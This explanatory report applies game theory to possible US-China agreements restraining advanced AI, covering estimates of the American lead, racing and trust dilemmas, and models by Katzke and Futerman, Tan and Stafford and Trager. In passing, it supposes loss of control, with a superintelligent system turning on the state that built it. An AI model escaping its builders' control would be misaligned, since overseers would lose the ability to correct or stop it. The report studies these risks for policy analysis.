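# When Governments Agree to Restrain Advanced AI: Relative Lead, Incentives and the Nuclear and Climate Precedents

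## What would governments be agreeing to, and why is it hard?

In an international agreement on advanced AI, governments would commit to limiting or managing how they, and the companies on their territory, develop or use the most capable AI systems. Proposals range from an emergency telephone line to a worldwide halt on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. The United States and China matter most to any such deal because their companies build almost all of the strongest systems. Each would have to limit, slow or stop some part of its own AI development or use, and whether this restraint is wise depends heavily on what the other does. Explanations of why such agreements are hard to reach therefore usually start with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another.

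### From a hotline to a halt

The least demanding agreement is a channel for incidents, so that officials on each side know whom to call when an AI system causes serious trouble across a border. It takes no capability away from anyone. The US and China agreed to open one in September 2026, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify a call. (The two governments also agreed to refer to AI in general as "super intelligence", so in official documents the word no longer implies AI beyond human ability.)

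Limits on military use would require somewhat more of governments. A government might promise, for instance, that a human, not an AI system, will decide on any use of nuclear weapons, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024. Such a promise rules out one use of AI without restricting its development, but outsiders can hardly tell whether AI software has become part of a chain of command.

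Shared testing practice means that governments test models using methods they both accept and exchange the results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already do this. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, well below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. But Britain and the US are allies, and they were testing a third country's model. If American and Chinese officials tested each other's models, they would learn things about hacking that neither government likes to share.

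A further step would be to cap compute, the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. A cap alone would not freeze AI, because better data and algorithms keep letting developers get more from the same compute (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Scher and colleagues therefore add limits on research, and they intend the combination as a halt to superintelligence that could last for decades.

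The two papers differ a little on who would sign. Scher and colleagues want the US and China to lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every state, while Finke assumes the NATO members and China. None of them thinks an agreement between just two countries would be enough for long. Scher and colleagues expect that if the US and China paused without global enforcement, the next closest competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

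### How far ahead the United States is

The US is currently the leading state, whose AI developers have the most capable systems, and China is the trailing state, behind but still able to compete. Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on a combined index of many benchmarks, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the US. It finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Finke starts from this seven-month gap in thinking about a treaty.

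An average over several years can hide recent changes, and there were many in 2026. In April, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined by then, and put its lag at about eight months (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own published benchmarks implied a lag of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a well-known public coding benchmark, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a coding test that CAISI had kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. The gap in hacking ability was somewhat narrower. Import AI (2026) reported AISI's finding that recent open models from China matched closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

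For a few weeks after Kimi K3 was released, it seemed to many observers that the United States had lost its lead. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought China had caught up. The newsletter Interconnects gave a more cautious estimate, that China was still three to five months behind. By September K3 had slipped from third place to ninth on one widely followed ranking because American companies had released newer models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

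*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), shows most clearly how much the estimated gap depends on the measure used. The Chinese model K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which leans towards agent tasks and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. Both figures measure how long ago American models were as good as K3. scaling01 also forecast that a Chinese company would match Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, nearly nine months after its April release. That forecast is closer to what a government weighing a pause needs to know, but it is much less certain.

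The latest figures suggest that American companies lead Chinese ones by roughly seven to nine months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), while Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores 158, according to the Washington think tank SCSP (*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, 2026). Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so an eight-point gap equals about seven months. This estimate is crude, partly because Chinese companies have released other models since K3. At the end of November, Ahmed wrote that the lag could be up to nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). New American restrictions are part of the reason. A rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' access to advanced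 US chips in overseas data centres. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects to go a year or more between major releases instead of six months, according to The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

The US lead over China is much larger in chips than in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year while the US kept far more chips, and better ones. Chinese models did not quite catch up, but the imbalance in chips is real. In a single year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu together, by Epoch AI's count. The lead in models is only a matter of months, partly because of good engineering and partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.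 According to SCSP, Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese firms, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) warned that distillation could undercut the chip controls. SCSP concedes that benchmarks cannot separate what Chinese engineers worked out for themselves from what they copied.

Chips also matter after a model is built, because they limit how many copies a country can run and how fast. A country's position in deployment, meaning how widely its firms and public bodies use AI, can differ from its position in chips or models. Axios noted that K3 cost 40% less than its American rivals and that buyers could run it on their own machines, so a state can trail in models and still spread AI quickly through its economy. Which of these leads matters depends on the agreement. A tight cap on training compute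 would probably require the US to give up more, because it has more chips to leave idle.

The size of the lead may also depend on American behaviour. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the figure to look for is the gap that would remain if the US slowed down. Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US-only pause. If much of China's progress derives from American models and chips, Chinese developers would slow down too and catching up would take longer, though nobody has a good estimate of how much longer.

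### Three games

Suppose each government can choose only between restraint and racing, which means developing as fast as possible and accepting more risk in order to be first. The tables below give the value of each outcome, with the American payoff before the Chinese one. The numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters. In the prisoner's dilemma they look like this:

| | China restrains | China races |
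|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China shows restraint, the US gets 5 from racing and 3 from restraint. If China races, the US gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraint. The US does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. The joint race is still stable because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Joint restraint is not stable, because either side could get 5 instead of 3 by racing.

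Now swap the 5 and the 3, so that each side likes joint restraint best. A government might see things this way if it believed that even a lone winner would probably lose control of what it had built. This is the trust dilemma, which game theorists also call the stag hunt:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| US races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Joint restraint and a joint race are both Nash equilibria here, and which one the two sides reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one third. If being left behind were a disaster worth −9 instead of 0, *p* would have to exceed five sixths. A government can therefore sincerely want restraint and still race because it fears being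 left behind.

Deadlock is a different kind of difficulty. In this game a government prefers a joint race to joint restraint, perhaps because it doubts the dangers of AI and expects large gains:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a deadlock, both governments race because each prefers that to joint restraint. More trust or better inspection would not help, because neither would gain from an agreement. One government with these preferences is enough to prevent restraint. If Washington has deadlock preferences and Beijing has those of the trust dilemma, Beijing will expect Washington to race and will race as well.

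Two governments' incentives to cheat can vary by provision. Neither side has much to gain from cheating on a hotline, but the temptation to cheat on a training cap is obvious.

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how states without aggressive aims can still end up in something like these races. The security dilemma is that when a state takes steps to make itself safer, it often makes other states less safe, and those states respond in kind. Jervis thought the dilemma was most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI makes that distinction hard to draw, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a state repair its own systems or break into another's. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT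 as examples of how AI could make it easier to find and "weaponize" such flaws, ABC News reported.

### When the game repeats

Rivals usually meet more than once, which can make cooperation possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the US and China play the game every year, and each shows restraint for as long as the other does but races forever after the first violation. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. This weight is lower for a government that is impatient or doubts the contest will continue.

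Steady restraint brings 3 every year, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings 5 once and then 1 every year, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good when

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from undetected cheating and the payoff from a joint race. At a weight of 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and cheating only 9. At 0.3, cheating is worth more, about 5.4 compared with 4.3 for restraint. Slow detection raises the required weight, to about 0.71 if a cheater collects 5 a year for two years before the other side notices.

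All of this assumes that the victim can still punish the cheater. If one round of cheating settles the contest for good, the cheater avoids the years of joint racing that were supposed to deter it. If the winner then gets 5 every year, cheating beats restraint at any weight on the future, and the gain from cheating grows with that weight. If cheating has a one-in-four chance of being decisive, the weight needed to sustain restraint rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, and at one in two no weight below 1 is enough.

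People disagree about whether AI is such a contest. Scher and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years. In that case, a secret head start of half a year might be decisive. Since 2023, however, no American model has left China unable to compete, and the gap has narrowed as well as widened. But people still did most of the research during that period, so it is weak evidence about what happens once they no longer do.

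### Settling terms and enforcing them

So far we have assumed that there is only one possible agreement and asked whether anyone would keep it. Real negotiators have many to choose from, and they disagree about which is best. They have to decide where to set a compute cap, and whether it should apply equally to both countries or preserve the existing ratio of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal gives up the American technological lead, a term Washington would certainly contest.

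James Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), separated these two problems. States first have to agree on terms, and each may hold out in the hope that the other will give way. Then they have to enforce those terms, which is the problem in the repeated game. Fearon showed that a longer expected future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach, because states have more reason to hold out for better terms when they will live with them for longer.

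Suppose one version of a treaty gives the US 4 points a year and China 2, another version gives the reverse, and a joint race gives each side 1. Over a two-year treaty, the better version gives a government 4 more points than the worse one. Over a twenty-year treaty, it gives 40 more. A government that holds out for a year loses the same amount in both cases, because it gets 1 point that year instead of the 2 it would get by accepting the worse version. A longer treaty is therefore harder to reach, because each government has more reason to hold out for better terms. It is also easier to keep, because a government that cheats has more years of cooperation to lose.

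One way to avoid this problem is to make the deal short, so that a government that accepts poor terms can soon renegotiate them. Finke sees advantages in a fixed time limit with a vote on renewal, above all that everyone can tell when the limit has passed. But developers who felt sure that a cap was about to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, and governments would need further restrictions to stop them.

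## What must states believe for joint restraint to beat racing?

The payoffs in the games above were invented, and a government that filled in its own would be guessing too. It would have to estimate how likely people are to lose control of an advanced AI system, how bad that would be, how much it would gain by finishing first instead of second, and how close its rival is. These estimates determine whether it faces a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

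Nuclear weapons, by contrast, create a prisoner's dilemma in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, because the harm from a bomb falls on the other side. In the post's example, a state loses 1 by building a bomb and takes 2 from its rival if it gets the bomb first. A lone builder therefore gains 1 and its rival loses 2, while two builders lose 1 each. If the weapon might also ruin its builder, and that risk adds an expected loss of more than 1, building alone is worse than not building, so a state is no longer tempted to cheat on a rival that holds back.

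### How much danger is enough

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) calculated when joint restraint beats racing. In their model for RAND, two identical countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. One country is certain to reach AGI first and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's probability of being first is *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

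With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, a country can expect these payoffs:

| Danger | Own choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | Baseline | 6 | 3 |
| *c* = 1 | Accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| *c* = 3 | Baseline | 6 | 1 |
| *c* = 3 | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When *c* is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 3, each country does best by matching the other, which makes it a trust dilemma (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game). The switch comes where

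*c* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

which is 2 in this example. The first factor on the right is how much speed improves a country's chances, and the second is the winner's advantage. A government could therefore think the prize enormous and still see little point in racing, if it believed that speed barely affected who won.

Greater danger reduces the trust a government needs for restraint to be the better bet. When *c* is 3, the rival must be more than two-thirds likely to restrain itself, but when *c* is 10, more than one-fifth is enough. Restraint is still unwise against a rival that is certain to race. If the rival accelerates, accelerating too is better by 2 at either level of danger, because the rival's haste has already exposed both countries to that danger.

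### The Manhattan Trap

Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as separate numbers, but Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two rise together. They opposed the idea of an American crash programme like the wartime atomic bomb project. A commission of the US Congress recommended such a programme in November 2024. Katzke and Futerman say anyone who wants one must believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They accept both assumptions and try to show that, if both hold, racing is self-defeating.

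One reason to prefer restraint is that racing could lead to war. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see a project to build it as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the work was finished. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The leading state would be safe from attack only if the rival did not grasp the stakes, could not see the project, or expected to win. A rival that does not grasp the stakes is not racing, so there is no need to race it. Data centres on that scale are very hard to hide. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leading state no spare time for safety. Better security would not solve this, because a rival that cannot steal the leading state's models has more reason to bomb its data centres.

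Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes advanced AI would give a state a decisive advantage should also think loss of control is more likely and would be worse. An advantage is likely to be decisive only if it appears quickly, since otherwise the rival would keep up or intervene. Methods of control are also most likely to fail when progress is very fast, because researchers have the least time to adapt them. Loss of control would be worse because a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could turn on the state that built it. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

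Even if the US won the race without a war or an accident, the outcome might be bad for Americans. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and a secret, hurried project would leave little room for democratic oversight. This risk is probably the weakest deterrent of the three, because some of the people deciding whether to race would themselves gain power, and the prospect seems unlikely to trouble Beijing much.

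The danger of war is also open to doubt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that officials with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Rendall et al. also find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Even then, a threat of attack would prevent a race only if the other side gave way. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), the claim that such threats will stop an American project assumes that the US would back down rather than risk a world war.

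Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (This is the game they describe, but their printed table matches it only if the column player's payoff comes first when only one state races.) With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still support a deal.

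But 0 seems a very mild penalty for ending up at the mercy of a state with a decisive military advantage. The required chance rises from 11% to about 58% if the penalty is −10, and to 92% if it is −90. The assumption that makes the race so dangerous, which favors restraint, also makes losing it terrible, which favors racing.

The argument is also weaker for a state whose rival has really stopped. That state could build superintelligence slowly and spend more time on safety, which would reduce the danger of losing control. But the rival might find out and either resume development or attack.

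### The case for racing anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started from much the same assumptions and reached the opposite conclusion. In June 2024 he urged the United States to compete fiercely, partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the US could use some of its lead to work on safety, then set the terms of an international regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China stands by while the US builds superintelligence, and then either accepts American terms or is easily defeated. It also depends on the US government wanting to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

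In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues instead that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable. A government that agreed with her might well prefer a joint race to joint restraint, as in the deadlock game.

Even a government that is quite worried about AI can decide to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, Washington thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America does not. If it considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as loss of control, racing carries a 10% chance of disaster and restraint carries 20%, so it races. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials could accept a double-digit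 risk of losing control for this sort of reason. But the same arithmetic can favour an agreement. If a treaty cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5%, restraint would be safer, even if Washington still thought AI was just as dangerous as before.

### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turned the case for racing into a mathematical result. Two states are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost *I* and has a probability *π* of getting a safe system worth *V*. Otherwise the system fails catastrophically and both states lose *D*. Tan lets the slower state have some share of the prize, but expects that share to be near zero. If it is exactly zero, the expected payoffs are

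first to deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better than going second whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. Within it, a state deploys a system it expects to make it worse off, because it would be even worse off if its rival deployed first.

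If *π* is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100, the thresholds are 12.5 and 37.5. With a prize worth 30, the state that deploys first can expect to lose 6 and the other 20. If the disaster were ten times worse, the lower threshold would stay at 12.5 but the upper one would rise to 262.5, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region without slowing the race. Tan infers that even a serious AI accident would change little unless governments altered the payoffs in response, for instance by agreeing to share the prize. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from attacking survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

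Distrust of the rival's competence strengthens the incentive to race. If a state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, then with *D* at 100, going first reduces the expected damage by 10. That covers the investment cost, so any prize, however small, justifies deployment. If both states think this way, each has more reason to hurry the more it worries about disaster.

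So far the comparison has been between going first and going second. But if neither state deploys, both get 0, which is better than losing 6 by deploying. Let *p* again be the chance that the rival holds back. A state that waits then loses 20(1 − *p*) on average, so in the example with a prize of 30, waiting is better when *p* is above 0.7. If the disaster is ten times worse, this threshold falls to 0.07. A larger disaster therefore strongly deters a state that has real doubts about whether its rival will deploy, but it does not deter a state that is sure its rival will.

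In those figures, losing the race means only missing the prize. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a plain-language version of the argument, stresses that governments would also fear losing their sovereignty. If being dominated by a rival with a working system adds a loss of 50, the required chance rises to 0.9 for the smaller disaster and about 0.23 for the larger.

Tan describes the model of Abraham and colleagues as one of states deciding whether to begin a race, and his own as one of states already racing, each assuming that the other will continue. The two results are therefore compatible. The disagreement that matters in practice is whether two governments could still believe each other's promises once they are racing.

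### Does it help to know where the rival stands?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that knowing more about a rival can make an AI race more dangerous, even though fear of the unknown drives much of the racing. It gave the first formal model of how competitors in AI trade safety for speed, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates compactly. In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of losing depends on enmity, *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy to see the other team win as to win itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks the other's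 victory is as bad as disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake it by choosing safety just below *s* − Δ. A victory like that is worth about *s* − Δ to the trailing team, while defeat is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore overtake if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader cannot choose a safety level above Δ/*e* without being overtaken. If *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the maximum is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could be completely safe. If two teams are evenly matched, both give up safety altogether.

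*Racing to the precipice* shows, surprisingly, that a race can be more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety averages one third, and the risk rises to 67%. A team that knows it is level with its rival can win outright with a tiny cut in safety, but a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to make the same cut because it would only slightly improve its chances. With capabilities still public, adding a third team raises the risk to 75%, while halving the enmity between two teams lowers it to about 42%.

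Even in this model, if the gap is more than half the possible range, the leader can be safer knowing it than not knowing it. The gap is that large in only one case in four, so knowing it still makes the outcome worse on average. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager refined the question in a 2024 article on uncertainty and risk in technology races. Abraham and colleagues cite it as evidence that changing what rivals know about each other can promote cooperation. In practice, states would need to decide which facts to reveal and when.

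Tan sees a similar pattern in monitoring. A state that can confirm its rival is years from deployment has time to put safety first. But a trailing state that discovers its rival is nearly finished might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues contains no agreement, so the teams learn only how capable the others are, not whether they are keeping a promise. The result is therefore not a case against inspecting compliance with a treaty. A state that learns its rival has stopped has more reason to hold back, but it has more reason to cut corners if it learns that the rival is level with it. Unfortunately, an inspector with access to a rival's data centres would probably learn something about both its compliance and its capability.

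### How soon the race might end

Beliefs about timing matter as well. Abraham and colleagues also analysed a version in which two countries earn ordinary returns from AI, round after round, until AGI arrives. Let *q* be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. If each country must stick to one pace throughout, joint restraint is stable when

((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) × (1 − *q*)/*q* < *C* − *F*.

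Here *C* is what a country earns per round when both stay at baseline, and *F* is what it earns by accelerating alone. With the earlier numbers and a *c* of 1, the large bracket equals 1. If AGI is ten rounds away on average, a country has to earn only about 0.11 more per round at the baseline pace than by accelerating, but if AGI is two rounds away on average, it has to earn 1 more.

The slower country might well earn less, since customers tend to prefer the better product. Abraham and colleagues therefore also let each country threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. That threat can sustain restraint if AGI is distant enough and both countries earn more at baseline than they would in a joint race. A government that expects AGI soon therefore has the least to fear from the threat, even though it has the strongest reason to want an agreement.

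*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is more pessimistic about repeated play. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the US and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose to sabotage each other. He then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each strengthens the incentive to compete, even repeated play, which usually makes cooperation easier. Conditions for cooperation, specifically to prevent proliferation, appear only when he includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. Both RAND studies make cooperation depend heavily on shared danger, but they build that danger into the payoffs, so their agreement doesn't show how large the danger is.

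### Beliefs are inputs

The modellers choose the numbers for how dangerous AI is, what winning is worth and what a rival intends, then work out what follows, so a government cannot learn those numbers from the models. The modellers also simplify a great deal, for example by treating each state as a single decision-maker, although companies do most of the development. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and interpret it the same way, and they note that differing perceptions could change their results. For example, if Washington put *c* at 1 and Beijing put it at 3, Washington would race, and Beijing would race in response.

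Other assumptions matter just as much. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, one reckless country causes the full danger, and a second adds no more. If a second racer added more than 2 to the expected loss in the numerical example, a country would be wise to hold back even if its rival was racing. They also note that the second country to reach AGI might benefit from the first one's work. Chinese companies already use distillation to copy some of their rivals' work, and the more they can copy, the smaller the winner's advantage.

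The evidence is consistent with very different beliefs. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, thought it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. The military benefit of finishing first is also uncertain. James Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If he is right, a state could survive finishing second, which weakens both Aschenbrenner's case for racing and Katzke and Futerman's case against it.

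It is also unclear what the two governments believe about each other. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US has not consistently been racing, though it has since tightened limits on Chinese access to chips abroad. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public words and actions. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the claim that China is racing comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the US. Rendall and colleagues warn that if this claim becomes widely believed, China may feel compelled to start racing.

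## Does a large lead make agreement more or less likely?

A state that is far ahead can slow down and stay ahead, but it also has less to fear from a race, so it is hard to guess whether a growing lead makes it more or less willing to accept an agreement. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks there would be no talks if China were ahead, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Theorists who have modelled the question disagree. In one model, the leading state refuses a deal once its lead is large. In another, a large lead makes it willing to pause no matter how small it thinks the danger is.

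### A deal that lets the leading state finish

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft they marked as preliminary, studied a trade of knowledge for restraint. Two states accumulate knowledge of ordinary AI one step at a time, and the lead is the number of steps between them. Each period of the game runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one step. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
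3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many steps it will take.
4. If the race is still on, the state that is ahead can give the other some or all of the steps it lacks.

In their main example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, and each new step at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the transformative one. Research costs 1 per period, and each state that does it causes expected accident damage of 0.25 per period to itself and 0.25 to its rival. Each step of knowledge brings in 0.9 per period, which a state keeps while it alone has the step and splits equally with its rival once both have it. After the race, the winner gains 1 per period for good and the loser's payoff falls by 4. A payoff next period counts for 95% of the same payoff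 now.

Under the deal, the trailing state does no research. Whenever the leading state makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery, so its lead stays the same. The leading state is certain to make the transformative discovery and doesn't have to share anything in return when it does. If it ever fails to share when required, or if the trailing state does any research, both race from then on. The trailing state gives up its chance of winning, but its knowledge grows almost as fast as if it had done the work itself. Both states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

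Whether they accept depends on the lead:

| Lead, in steps | Trailing state | Leading state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | Accepts | Race |
| 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Deal |
| 3 or more | Accepts | Refuses | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Racing lowers the trailing state's payoff by 1.25 per period through research and accidents. With these numbers, a state one step behind has about a 35% chance of winning a race, which is high enough to make racing worthwhile. At two steps behind, the chance is about 24%, and the state prefers free knowledge to racing.

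If the leading state refuses to hand over a step, it gains 0.45 per period from having that step to itself but loses 0.25 per period from the accidents of a rival that has gone back to research. Refusing is therefore worth about 0.2 per period while the race lasts, but it carries the risk of losing the race, which would leave the leading state worse off by 5 per period for ever. Refusing also widens the lead by a step. If the lead is two steps, refusing would put the rival three steps behind with about a 17% chance of winning, which is too dangerous for the leading state. If the lead is three steps, refusing would put the rival four steps behind with about a 12% chance of winning, and the leading state accepts that risk and refuses.

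A big enough lead can prevent a race because a rival with no hope of winning stops trying. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect and find that it holds only when ordinary AI knowledge is not too valuable. In the example, a state with no chance of winning would give up research unprompted if each step brought in less than about 0.33 per period. If a step brought in between 0.33 and 0.5, it would keep going, but the leading state would share knowledge however far ahead it was, to prevent the rival's accidents. Above 0.5, a leading state that feels safe would rather keep its discoveries, and the hopeless rival continues its research because the knowledge alone makes it worthwhile. The example's 0.9 is well above that level. If knowledge is more valuable still, there is no lead at which both states accept.

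Advanced AI probably belongs towards the valuable end of this range. Chinese companies earn money from models that trail the American ones by months, so they would have good commercial reasons to keep developing AI even if Beijing gave up on reaching superintelligence first. A growing American lead would therefore not end the race by itself.

### Why higher stakes can help

In this model, a bigger prize can make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager reran the example with a smaller penalty for losing, 1 per period instead of 4, the states could not agree at any gap. The trailing state was willing to accept a deal even when it was only one step behind, but the leading state refused at every gap. Losing would leave the leader worse off by 2 per period instead of 5, so it had much less reason to give something up for certainty.

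Higher stakes make the leading state willing to share at larger leads, but they also make the trailing state refuse a deal until it is further behind. A deal is possible when the largest lead at which the leading state will share is at least as large as the smallest lead at which the trailing state will accept. Stafford and Trager found that this required high stakes, discoveries that came quickly and were each unlikely to end the race, and ordinary knowledge of moderate value.

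The requirement that the end of the contest be far off matters a great deal for AI. If both governments thought the next two or three discoveries might be decisive, the trailing state would get only a few shared steps before it lost for good, so knowledge sharing better suits a government that expects a long contest.

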